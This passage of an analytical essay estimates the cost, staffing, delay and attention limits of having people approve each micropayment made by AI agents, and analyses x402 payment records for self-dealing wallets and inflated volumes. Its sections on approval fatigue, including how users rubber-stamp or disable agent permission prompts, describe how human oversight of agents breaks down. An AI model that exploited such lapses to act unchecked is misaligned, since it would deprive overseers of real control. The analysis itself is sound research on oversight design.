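An approval therefore costs between about 3 and 10 cents. The seconds per approval are an assumption, but one experiment supports them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds on average, or about 7.9 seconds per action, which comes to 5.5 cents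 at $25 an hour. Their 18 requests were all different, and someone who sees the same kind of lookup 400 times would probably answer faster, perhaps because she reads less.

If an approval takes ten seconds, approving a one-cent lookup costs 6.9 cents of the consultant's time, about seven times the price of the lookup. She would have to decide within 1.44 seconds for the approval to cost less than the purchase. For a call priced at a tenth of a cent, she would have 0.144 seconds, less time than most people need to react to a light coming on. Approving 400 lookups would cost $27.78 in time for $4.00 of data, or $111 if her time is worth $100 an hour.

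The price matters because it usually limits what a refusal can save. If an approval costs seven cents and the payment is one cent, the approval loses money even when every payment is bad. More generally, asking a person pays off only if

q × c × L > s × w / 3,600,

where q is the chance that the payment is bad, c is the chance that she would catch it, and L is the loss if it goes through. Suppose one payment in a hundred is bad, she catches every bad one, and the loss is the price. Ten-second approvals then pay off only for purchases above $6.94.

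However, L can be far larger than the price. For instance, buying the finance director's home address for one cent could do thousands of dollars of harm. If the harm is $10,000, a one-in-100,000 chance of it justifies a ten-second look, provided that the consultant would recognise the problem. Comparing the cost of approval with the price shows that approving ordinary lookups wastes money, but some one-cent payments may still be worth checking.

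### Numbers

The number of people an agent keeps busy depends on how fast it pays:

people = r × s / 3,600,

where r is the number of payments per hour. At ten seconds each, one person clears 2,880 payments in an eight-hour day without breaks. During that day, an agent outruns her as soon as it pays more than once every ten seconds. Agents don't go home, though. One that pays every 30 seconds around the clock makes 2,880 payments a day, so it already fills her whole shift. If she also takes weekends off, the agent outruns her at one payment every 42 seconds.

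The table uses ten-second approvals, eight-hour shifts and $25 an hour.

| One agent's payments, day and night | Payments per day | Approvers needed per day | Wages per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 1 | $200 |
| One a second | 86,400 | 30 | $6,000 |
| Three a second | 259,200 | 90 | $18,000 |
| 100 a second | 8.64 million | 3,000 | $600,000 |

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells blockchain data, describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, or about three a second. Each was for about seven tenths of a cent. Approving each payment, at ten seconds apiece, would have taken about 36,700 hours and cost $917,000 in wages, for roughly $92,000 of purchases. All the payments went to a single address, which has sent almost nothing out, so the buyer and seller may have the same owner.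 Even if they do, the wallet shows that software can already pay so fast that approving each payment would keep 90 people busy every day.

A large company could hire 90 people, but not enough to approve *Bajillion*'s target of hundreds of millions of payments a second. Nobody runs payments on that scale, but at 300 million a second, ten-second approvals would occupy three billion people at any moment. Covering three shifts would take nine billion, which is more people than are alive.

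### All x402 payments in May 2026

CryptoSlate applied its 5 to 15 seconds to the whole x402 market, using Artemis's count of 2.89 million payments in May 2026:

2,890,000 × 5 / 3,600 = 4,014 hours

2,890,000 × 15 / 3,600 = 12,042 hours.

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so approving every payment would have taken 25 to 75 people. Their wages would have totalled $100,000 to $301,000, or 8 to 25 per cent of the month's volume, which CryptoSlate reports as $1.19 million. That is a lot to pay for supervision, but a medium-sized office would have had enough staff to do it.

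The article's figures for volume and average size do not agree. It gives an average payment of $0.52, but

$1,190,000 / 2,890,000 = $0.41.

An average of $0.52 would require a volume of about $1.50 million. The article appeared before May was over, so its count may be a few days short. Artemis's published figures don't settle the question, because its report with Visa stops at 21 April 2026 and gives totals since x402's launch instead of monthly figures. Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base records rising AI agent commerce* (2026) reports a count from the Base network itself: 3.1 million payments worth $1.2 million in the 30 days to 29 May, an average of $0.39. Base's count for one network is slightly higher than CryptoSlate's for the whole protocol, so the two probably filter payments differently. Both sets of totals still give an average of about 40 cents.

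Approval time depends only on the number of payments, but their average size affects how expensive approval looks relative to the payments. Stripe's card fee on a 41-cent payment would be 31 cents, three times the cost of a 15-second approval. For a payment of a tenth of a cent, a 5-second approval costs 35 times the price. A market with an average payment of 41 cents contains both kinds, and a single percentage for the whole market doesn't show the difference.

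The number of approvers needed grows with the number of payments. Merit's *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), a newsletter from a company that runs indexes of machine payments, counts 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July. Approving them at 5 to 15 seconds each would have taken 18,750 to 56,250 hours, or about 117 to 352 full-time people. Merit and Artemis may count payments differently, so the rise from May is uncertain. Merit also reports that almost all the payments were for fractions of a cent, so the wages for approving a typical payment would have been many times its price.

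A monthly total also doesn't show how busy individual days are. Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* (2026), which repeats another outlet's analysis of Artemis data, gives 159,600 x402 payments on Base for 13 March and 672,800 for 10 June. At ten seconds each, approving them would take 55 people on the March day and 234 on the June day. A company that hired enough people for an average day would fall behind on the busiest days, and its agents would have to wait.

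### Delay

An approval holds up everything that depends on the purchase. The delay it adds to a task is

delay = k × (a + s),

where k is the number of payments that must follow one another, a is the time before the approver looks at each prompt, and s is the time she then spends on it.

Suppose the agent is tracing who owns a freight company. Each record names the parent company, so the agent must read one record before it can request the next. With five layers of ownership, k is 5. If the consultant is at her desk and answers at once, approvals add 50 seconds. If she is in meetings and gets to each prompt after 20 minutes, they add about an hour and 40 minutes, although she still spends only 50 seconds on them.

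Most of her 400 lookups don't depend on one another. The agent can request 400 quotes at once and show her all the prompts together, but she will need 67 minutes to answer them. If four colleagues shared the prompts with her, they could finish in about 13 minutes. They could not speed up the ownership search, because the next prompt doesn't exist until somebody answers the current one.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a theoretical paper without measurements, makes a similar distinction. It defines "time-to-authorized-action" as the time until an agent can take an action that somebody has ratified or that falls within preset limits. Each wait for a person adds roughly its full length to that time if the steps run one after another, but if they run side by side, the waits overlap and can't simply be added up.

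Payments for a language model's text are the extreme case, because the model produces each token after the one before. If the consultant approved a separate voucher for every token of a 1,000-token answer, she would spend

1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds,

or 2 hours and 47 minutes, on text that costs 2.5 cents at the Machine Payments Protocol guide's sample price. A hundred assistants could not shorten this, because only one voucher is ever waiting.

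Delay makes approval impossible when a purchase has to happen before a person could respond. Suppose a car's navigation software needs to buy traffic data for a junction three seconds ahead. An approval that takes five seconds comes too late, whatever the approver earns.

More often, the problem with delay is that a person has to stay nearby. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an announcement from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, notes that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every file change and command. The same applies to an agent that buys data overnight. If the first prompt comes at 11 p.m. and the consultant gets up at 7 a.m., the agent waits eight hours for approval to spend one cent.

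Hiring exactly the number of approvers that the payment rate calls for also causes delay. When prompts arrive at random and each takes the same time to answer, queueing theory gives the average wait before an approver starts on one:

wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u)),

where u is the share of her time she is busy. With ten-second approvals, the wait averages 5 seconds if she is busy half the time and 45 seconds if she is busy 90 per cent of the time. If she is busy all the time, the queue tends to keep growing. A company that wants quick answers has to pay people to sit idle for part of the day.

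### Attention

People can keep up with prompts and still not consider them. A useful measure is

attention = c − f,

where c is the share of bad requests a person refuses, as in the cost formula, and f is the share of good requests that she refuses. If she approves everything, or refuses at random, the result is zero, because her answer doesn't depend on what she is looking at.

In Yan's experiment, 11 of the 18 actions were necessary for the tasks that participants had set the assistant, and seven went beyond them. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually refused 59.6 per cent of the unnecessary actions and 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones, a difference of about 54 percentage points. They therefore mostly paid attention over 18 prompts. But 12 of these 34 participants approved travel insurance for $12 and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass, although nobody had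 asked for either. Some of them may have wanted these extras rather than approved them carelessly.

Developers who use coding agents see many more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates do not prove that users have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97 per cent of an agent's commands if 97 per cent were harmless. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were harmful.

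Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3 per cent of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. The testers and ordinary users are different groups, but the comparison suggests that c − f can fall almost to zero within a long session.

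Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why an automated check, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands, would replace the prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. The decline over a session is harder to explain by Anthropic's interest, and it fits what researchers without a competing product have found.

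*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Earlier research on permission prompts and warnings, cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs, and that showing users a request does not ensure that they understand it.

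Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The rate was 61 per cent among developers who carefully read the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. The action developers most often approved this way was access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools, at 36 per cent. This category would include an x402 purchase.

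Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, so it shows an association and not a cause.

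Users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, examined 290 reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved everything in advance, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a short command that ran a long script.

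Coding commands differ from purchases in ways that could push attention in either direction. A payment prompt with a seller, an item and a price is easier to read than a line of code. On the other hand, a wrong command can destroy a week's work, while a wrong lookup usually wastes a cent, so the consultant has less reason to look closely. Suppose that her attention follows the testers' pattern, and that 20 of her 400 prompts are visibly wrong and spread evenly through the list. She would catch 17 per cent of the 2.5 bad prompts among the first 50 and 5 per cent of the other 17.5:

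2.5 × 0.17 + 17.5 × 0.05 = 1.3.

She would spend 67 minutes, worth $27.78, to stop about one bad purchase in twenty and save 1.3 cents.

Nearly halving the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. Yan tested two other arrangements, one in which a model let some actions through automatically and another in which participants wrote rules beforehand. Both cut the prompts from 18 to about 10 or 11 per person, but people approved 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions they saw in the first arrangement and 67 per cent in the second, compared with 40 per cent when they saw every action. The groups are not strictly comparable, because participants who wrote rules saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them. A range of 10 to 18 prompts is also too narrow to test fatigue that sets in after 50.

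The kind of request also seems to matter. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but users are evidently still willing to reject something they can judge.

### What more money and staff can change

Spending more money removes the cost limit, which only means that an approval isn't worth its price. A hospital or bank might reasonably spend $1 checking a one-cent purchase of somebody's medical or credit data. The consultant could do the same for port traffic counts, though it would be foolish.

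An organisation can approve more payments by adding staff, up to rates that no agent is known to have reached. An individual can make only about 2,880 ten-second decisions in a working day. The consultant could hire clerks, but they wouldn't know which records her report needed until she told them. If she told them to "approve company records under two cents", she would have made one decision instead of 400, and the clerks would be applying her standing approval by hand. A program could do that for less money, though a clerk might notice something odd that the program would miss.

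Staff can also reduce delay, but only the time spent waiting for somebody to look. If enough approvers are idle at every hour of the day and night, a falls almost to zero. The time to read each prompt remains, so k payments in a row still take at least k × s seconds, whatever the budget. If the task has to finish sooner than that, a person can't approve each payment before it is made.

Attention improves somewhat with money, at a steep price. A company could limit each approver to 50 prompts at a time, but in Anthropic's experiment even people early in a session caught only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. Several people could check each prompt instead. If each had a 13.6 per cent chance of catching a bad one, independently of the others, then 15 people would catch

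1 − (1 − 0.136)^15 = 0.89,

or 89 per cent of them, the same as the automated check. At ten seconds each, they would cost $1.04 per payment. The real number would probably be higher, because people tend to miss the same things, and each may relax in the knowledge that fourteen others are looking.

An employer could also require people to take longer, though none of these studies tested whether that works. Extra seconds can help only with attention, and they make the limits on cost, numbers and delay worse. If the consultant spent a minute on each lookup, an approval would cost 42 cents, she could approve 480 a day, and approving the 1,000 tokens one by one would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Spending less time on each payment makes approval cheaper and faster, but it also makes her less likely to notice anything wrong.

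## What payment records show about size, volume and who pays

The number of approvals a person would face depends on how often their agents pay. x402 leaves a better record of payments than most systems because every "exact" payment is a public entry on a blockchain. KPMG's *The next era of payments* reports that, as of February 2026, 417,010 buyers had made 161 million payments worth $43.6 million to 83,000 sellers, or about 387 payments per buyer. However, each entry contains little more than two wallet addresses, a sum and a time, so it doesn't distinguish an agent's payment from a simple script's.

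Estimates of the total amount paid also differ widely. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days, which ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. The blockchain data firm Allium found about $3 million. Artemis counted $1.6 million after filtering out wallets that pay themselves or pass money in circles.

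### Finding x402 payments on a blockchain

Ling and colleagues made the most thorough count in their July 2026 study of payment records, which also produced the estimates of network fees. They first had to identify x402 payments, which have no label on the blockchain because the request and the 402 reply happen between ordinary web servers. On Base, the USDC contract logs an event whenever a signed EIP-3009 authorization is used, but other software uses these authorizations too. In the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, the contract logged 140.3 million such events, worth $772 million.

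Ling and colleagues counted a payment only if it had the authorization event and came from one of 129 addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators. This left 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,383.81, from 491,587 payer wallets to 116,781 recipients. Counting every USDC transfer from the 5,587 addresses that submitted such authorizations would have given $42.3 billion, because those addresses also move large sums unrelated to x402.

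The second condition removed 2.5 per cent of the events but 94 per cent of the money, because 57,356 transfers above $1,000, or 0.04 per cent of all the events, carried 89 per cent of the value. Counting by the authorization alone therefore gives a very large total. Bitquery, whose headline put x402 at $2.6 billion in a single month, used this method on five blockchains. It found that the chains were "running five different businesses on one signature".

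Ling and colleagues' total depends on the list of facilitators being complete. There is no official register, so they combined two independent lists, which agreed on 29 of the 30 names. On Solana, which has no equivalent event, they counted every USDC transfer whose fee a listed facilitator had paid. The count came to 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, which they treat as an upper limit and keep separate from the Base figures.

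### Payments between linked wallets

A company can inflate these counts by paying itself. It has a reason to, because public rankings order x402 services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment counts as a selling point. Paying itself costs very little, since the facilitator pays the network fee and the company gets its own money back.

An honest agent buying one-cent lookups produces identical sums, regular timing and nonstop activity, the signs investigators usually look for in fake trading. A shared source of funds does not prove fake trading either, since a company that supplies wallets for its customers' agents may top them all up from one account. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group that spent it. They grouped wallets that had the same special-purpose funder or an improbable shared pattern of characters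 in their addresses. They did not link wallets through exchanges or other widely used addresses, because that could have grouped unrelated wallets. They then sorted every payment into one of three categories.

| Category | Share of payments | Share of value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal: payer and payee are in the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
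| Unattributed: the payee is outside any group the payer belongs to | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

Three wallets made nearly all the fictitious payments by paying themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. Other wallets paid themselves about 426,000 times. The remaining 1.5 million or so fictitious payments came from four closed groups, whose collecting wallets received a total of $779,489 and sent nothing outside their groups.

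The largest internal group belongs to a service called lnpay. One address gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments, averaging 1.3 cents, to a single collecting wallet. That wallet took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the address that funded the wallets. The operator produced 23 per cent of all x402 payments on Base at a net cost of $6,917. Another group, run from four main payer wallets, made 8.9 million payments, of which 1,139 went to outsiders.

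Internal payments can reflect real purchases. An agent-wallet company might record its customers' purchases as transfers between its own wallets, much as a card processor keeps internal accounts. Ling and colleagues accept this possibility and argue only that such payments cannot count as independent demand. The research firm Four Pillars studied a similar case on the Polygon blockchain. On 18 January 2026, 30 new wallets began paying one cent at a time to AIsa, a platform through which agents buy data from sites such as X. Each wallet made about 3,800 payments a day at a steady rate around the clock until around 1 February, when all 30 nearly stopped. Four Pillars could not tell whether this was a large trial by real agents or an attempt to inflate the figures.

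The grouping could be wrong in places, so Ling and colleagues tested how much it affects the result. If they reclassify every internal group for which they have only one kind of evidence, the share of payments on Base that are between linked wallets falls from 84.98 to 72.38 per cent. If they instead drop lnpay entirely, the share falls to 61.90 per cent, still a majority.

### How much money reaches independent sellers

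Ling and colleagues' upper limit on genuine commerce is $20,258,746, or about $72,000 a day, which is the total after removing only the fictitious payments. Their lower limit is $187,861, or about $670 a day, which counts only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The upper limit is 108 times the lower one, and they conclude that blockchain data cannot narrow the range.

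The lower limit is also uncertain. Some of the $187,861 could still come from sellers paying themselves, because failing to find a link between payer and seller does not prove that none exists. But the figure excludes payments to genuine sellers that never registered in Coinbase's catalogue.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 wallets as independent, manufactured or unclear, and the team trained three statistical models on the 438 wallets where a clear majority agreed. A majority vote of the models flagged 88 per cent of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. The researchers were right to leave this result out of their limits, because the labellers saw only summaries such as the number of payments, their size and the number of sellers, and may have mistaken honest automation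 for fakery. The consultant's agent, which makes 400 one-cent payments in an afternoon and then disappears, could easily have been flagged.

Some sellers have real customers. Levine names Firecrawl, which collects web pages for a cent a query, and a data service that sells to sales teams looking for leads. He bought the data for his article through an x402 service for 47 cents. But few sellers earn much. The 25,163 Base listings in Coinbase's catalogue use only 811 recipient wallets, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers sent one unpaid request to each of the 910 hosts behind those listings, 474 replied with a 402 and a price.

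### Buyers who do not sell

Writers on agent commerce often describe agents that buy from and sell to one another. Ling and colleagues tested for this with a standard measure of reciprocity:

ρ = (r − a) / (1 − a),

where r is the share of payer-to-seller links that also have a link in the other direction, and a is the share of all possible links that exist. A value of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 would mean that every buyer also sells to its seller. There were 718,668 links among 536,690 wallets, so a is only about 2.5 in a million and ρ is almost the same as r. The researchers found ρ = 0.0249, which means that about one link in 40 ran both ways.

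This doesn't suggest that the payments are fake, because ordinary shopping looks the same. The consultant, for example, has no reason to sell port traffic counts back to the firm that sold them to her. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that x402 already hosts a market in which agents trade with each other. The 40 busiest recipients also had hardly any customers in common, and the median pair had none. On Solana, 95 per cent of payers sent at least 90 per cent of their payments to a single recipient. A person supervising such a wallet would have many payments to review, but usually to only one seller.

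### How many of the buyers are agents

An independent buyer can still be a simple script, so Hodge tried to measure how much of the commerce came from agents. He started with 198.9 million payments, totaling $52.7 million, made on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He then applied two tests to the remaining $25.62 million.

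Under the permissive test, a payer could be an agent if a facilitator had submitted its payments and they varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. Payers that passed accounted for 7.5 per cent of the money, or about $1.9 million. Under the strict test, the pattern also had to last for months, and the payer had to appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers that passed this test accounted for 0.6 per cent, or about $154,000. That is about $9,600 a month over 16 months, which fits Hodge's statement that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

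Both tests would exclude the consultant's agent because its 400 lookups all cost the same, one cent each. Even if it bought from several sellers at different prices, it would fail the strict test because it worked for only one afternoon. Hodge acknowledges that he may be undercounting, since many agents today could be paying one service repeatedly.

Registration is also weak evidence that a payer is an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file with at least one working service. Most of the rest were placeholders. Hodge's strict test can therefore count a registered script as an agent and miss a capable agent that was never registered.

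Hodge's strict total is close to Ling and colleagues' lower limit, but neither figure can be used to confirm the other, because Hodge estimated how much came from agents, regardless of the seller, while Ling and colleagues estimated how much went to recognisable sellers, regardless of the buyer.

### Why the published averages disagree

Published averages for an x402 payment range from a fraction of a cent to 52 cents. The table gives the mean, which is total value divided by number of payments.

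| Mean payment | Source | Period | Payments counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cents | Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | All x402 payments on Base |
| 26 cents | Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | All, on three blockchains |
| 14 cents | Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Filtered for self-dealing and tests |
| 46 cents | Jin and colleagues, earlier version | September 2025 to February 2026 | Payments identified through USDC contracts |
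| 52 cents as printed, 41 from its own totals | CryptoSlate | May 2026 | Filtered by Artemis |
| 5.5 cents | Jin and colleagues, revised version | 30 days, probably in mid-2026 | Known facilitators on Base |
| 4 cents | iProUP, citing Token Terminal | Busiest week of 2026 | No filter stated |

Visa's figures seem to contradict each other. Its article, which accompanied a report that The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) dates to mid-July, puts the average x402 payment at "a fraction of a cent". But its totals are $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments, and

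$15,000,000 / 109,600,000 = $0.137,

or about 14 cents. The article makes the same claim about the Machine Payments Protocol, whose $25,000 over 115,000 payments comes to about 22 cents each. Both statements could be true if "average" meant the median, the payment in the middle when all of them are lined up by size. For instance, if nine payments in ten cost a tenth of a cent and the tenth cost $1.36, the mean would be 13.7 cents and the median a tenth of a cent. Visa does not specify which average it used, but Merit's observation that almost all payments in June were for fractions of a cent makes the median the likelier explanation.

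Filtering can also raise or lower the mean. Removing the fictitious payments lowers Ling and colleagues' mean from 32 cents to 19 cents, because the self-payments were comparatively large. Removing the internal payments as well raises it to 63 cents, because those were mostly tiny. Reasonable filtering choices can therefore produce averages more than three times apart from the same records.

Artemis keeps its filter's rules secret so that projects cannot design payments to get past it. According to Four Pillars, the filter classed 64 per cent of payments as artificial between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90 per cent on the worst day. A separate Four Pillars article, written about 250 days after x402's launch, reports that the share had dropped to between 20 and 30 per cent by then. The filter also misses some artificial payments. In the last two weeks of January it passed about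 2.2 million Polygon payments as real, 62 per cent of all the payments it accepted. By Four Pillars' count, the 30 synchronised wallets made 92 per cent of Polygon's payments in that period. Visa's 109.6 million "adjusted" payments may include many that Ling and colleagues would have called internal.

The lowest figures depend most on the period measured. iProUP, an Argentine business site, reports 8.7 million payments worth $367,950 in the busiest week of the year, or 4.2 cents each. Cryptopolitan, a crypto news site, also gives an average of just under 4 cents, down from tens of cents in late 2025, and lists the value on four blockchains for 17 August. Those four amounts add up to $367,949, so the two articles almost certainly use the same data for the same week. At that pace, a month would bring about 37 million payments worth $1.6 million, which is about 13 times as many payments as in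 CryptoSlate's May totals but only a third more money. Some of the difference comes from comparing filtered payments with apparently unfiltered ones.

The median payment is more useful than the mean for judging whether a person can approve each one. People approve payments one at a time, and the time it takes to approve a payment of a tenth of a cent is worth many times that amount, however large the mean is.

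### Sudden rises and falls

The number of payments has swung by a factor of ten or more within weeks. Wang and colleagues found a peak of about 3.5 million a day on Base and Solana in late 2025. *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026) reported a fall of more than 90 per cent in February. A repost of the article by the crypto exchange MEXC gives Artemis's figures of 731,000 payments a day in December and about 57,000 in February. Token Terminal's busiest week in August averaged 1.2 million a day. By autumn 2026, the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO reported about three million payments in the previous 30 days, or 100,000 a day. It used data from x402scan, a public site that tracks the protocol. The site lists nearly 236 million payments since launch, worth $56.5 million.

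These trackers use different rules, so the fall from August to the autumn may be smaller than the raw numbers suggest. BTC-ECHO gives no reason for the fall. Ling and colleagues traced most of the largest earlier swings to single operators, which may also explain this one. Daily payments rose by nearly two million when the three self-paying wallets started in November and dropped by 1.8 million when they stopped. On 1 January, the day Coinbase began charging for settlements, daily payments fell by 684,000, although some operators were winding down around the same time. On 9 June they rose by 395,000 because one payer began paying one recipient. That pair could account for more than half of the 672,800 payments on Base the following day.

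October 2025 was an exception. Payments rose sharply because people rushed to buy PING, a new token that its creators sold through x402. October also had the most payer wallets of any month, 175,234. The largest group of x402 users so far may have been people speculating on tokens, with few agents among them.

Grouped payments could also make activity look smaller than it is. If a seller moves its customers from "exact" payments to sessions, thousands of purchases turn into two or three blockchain entries. These reports don't show that this caused the autumn fall, but the number of settlements would drop whether buyers left or switched to sessions.

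### Payments per payer

Dividing Ling and colleagues' total by the number of payer wallets gives

136,708,672 / 491,587 = 278 payments in 280 days,

or about one a day. At ten seconds each, approving them would take a person less than an hour over nine months. But the largest payer alone made 8.44 per cent of the payments:

0.0844 × 136,708,672 / 280 = 41,200 a day.

Approving those payments would take 114 hours a day, or about 14 people working eight-hour shifts. Neither figure describes a typical agent, though either could be used to support a confident claim about approval.

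Most wallets made fewer payments than the mean. 112 wallets made more than half of all payments, averaging at least 610,000 each, while the other 491,475 averaged no more than 139. Nearly three-quarters of payers were active on only one day. The mean also changes with the mix of payers. It rose from 23 payments per wallet in October 2025 to 920 in December, while the number of payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791.

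The largest payer's figure has a different problem, because it spreads the payments over 280 days, and the wallet may not have been active on all of them. Ling and colleagues do not identify this payer, but it may be one of the three that paid themselves in November. If so, it made its 11.5 million payments in about 15 days, or nearly nine a second, and approving them would have protected nobody because the money never left the wallet.

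A wallet does not necessarily correspond to one agent. One operator ran lnpay's 337 wallets, and a platform can make payments for many customers from one wallet. When Ling and colleagues counted operators instead of wallets, three accounted for more than half of the payments. Spending is still concentrated after filtering. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets made roughly 90 per cent of Artemis's adjusted spending, an average of about $4,300 each.

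Jin and colleagues' revised study gives more recent figures for Base. Over 30 days, 16,892 buyers made 11.6 million payments, an average of 689 each, or 23 a day. Approving those would take a person about four minutes a day. But the study counted all payments by known facilitators, without removing linked wallets. It also found 84,314 "sellers", five for every buyer, whereas Coinbase's catalogue leads to 811 recipient wallets. Most of those sellers are probably just addresses that received money.

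The 20.5 million unattributed payments are a better guide to what an independent principal would face. They average about 45 for each of the 457,400 payers over 280 days, and a person could approve all 45 in under eight minutes. By contrast, each of the 30 Polygon wallets would have needed 10.6 hours of approvals a day for $38 of purchases.

Ling and colleagues measured how strongly payments followed a daily cycle in each wallet with at least 50 payments. A score of 0 means a constant rate day and night. The median was 0.08 for the fictitious payers, 0.12 for the linked groups and 0.79 for customers of advertised services outside those groups. A score of 0.79 means that payments run at 1.79 times the average rate at the busiest time of day and 0.21 times at the quietest. These customers' software seems to buy mostly when somebody is awake, so a person might often be available to answer a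 prompt. However, a job that runs automatically during office hours would produce the same pattern.

An average over months also hides how quickly payments arrive while an agent is working. The consultant's 400 lookups would average 1.4 payments a day over the 280 days, but on the afternoon she needed them she would have 67 minutes of prompts to answer. Ling and colleagues do not report how many payments an independent payer makes in its busiest hour, which would be a better guide than any of the averages to whether a person could keep up.

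## One approval that covers many payments

If the consultant had approved a budget that morning, her agent could make all 400 payments in its busiest hour without asking her. That would be 400 payments per approval, compared with 1 if she answered a prompt for each payment.

A budget limits the total amount the agent can spend, and the number of payments depends on the price of each one. If she allows B dollars and each payment costs p, the agent can make up to B / p payments. Her $5 covers 500 lookups at one cent or 5,000 calls at a tenth of a cent, and in either case she can lose at most $5.

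CryptoSlate expects x402's growth to depend on the ratio of payments to approvals. Its lowest scenario is 1 to 3 million payments a month, if wallets keep asking users each time, and its highest is 10 to 30 million, if users can approve budgets and lists of sellers. But a high ratio doesn't prove that anyone is buying anything useful. The three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 probably needed only a few decisions from whoever ran them.

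### Meters and advertising auctions

Households accepted very high ratios of charges to approvals long before software agents existed. If a home uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day at 20 cents each, a meter that counts watt-hours records 3.65 million charges a year, each for a fiftieth of a cent, under one contract. The household settles these charges in perhaps twelve bills, much as a session settles thousands of vouchers at once. As with vouchers, a comparison should count the individual charges rather than the bills that settle them.

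By signing the contract, a household consents to later charges at a set price per unit, usually with no limit on the total, so if it leaves a heater on all month, it owes for all of it. Similarly, a caller who pays by the minute decides once to dial, and a 20-minute call produces 20 charges. People can accept this because the units are identical, the price is known and there is one supplier. The consultant's agent, however, buys different records from several sellers, each with its own price.

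Online advertising is a closer match. When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, an exchange can offer the space to many advertisers' bidding programs, which have roughly a tenth of a second to answer. Each advertiser has decided beforehand whom it wants to reach, the most it will bid and how much it will spend in a day. At $2 per thousand displays, a $50 daily budget buys 25,000 displays at a fifth of a cent each. If the advertiser leaves the campaign unchanged for 30 days, one decision covers 750,000 charges.

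Nobody could approve those bids one at a time, because the page would finish loading before a person had read the first one. The budget limits the loss and the maximum bid limits each price, but neither stops the advertisement from appearing on a site the advertiser would never have picked, or in front of a program posing as a reader. Advertisers try to deal with this by listing permitted and blocked sites, and some pay other companies to check where their advertisements appeared.

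### Share trading and Knight Capital

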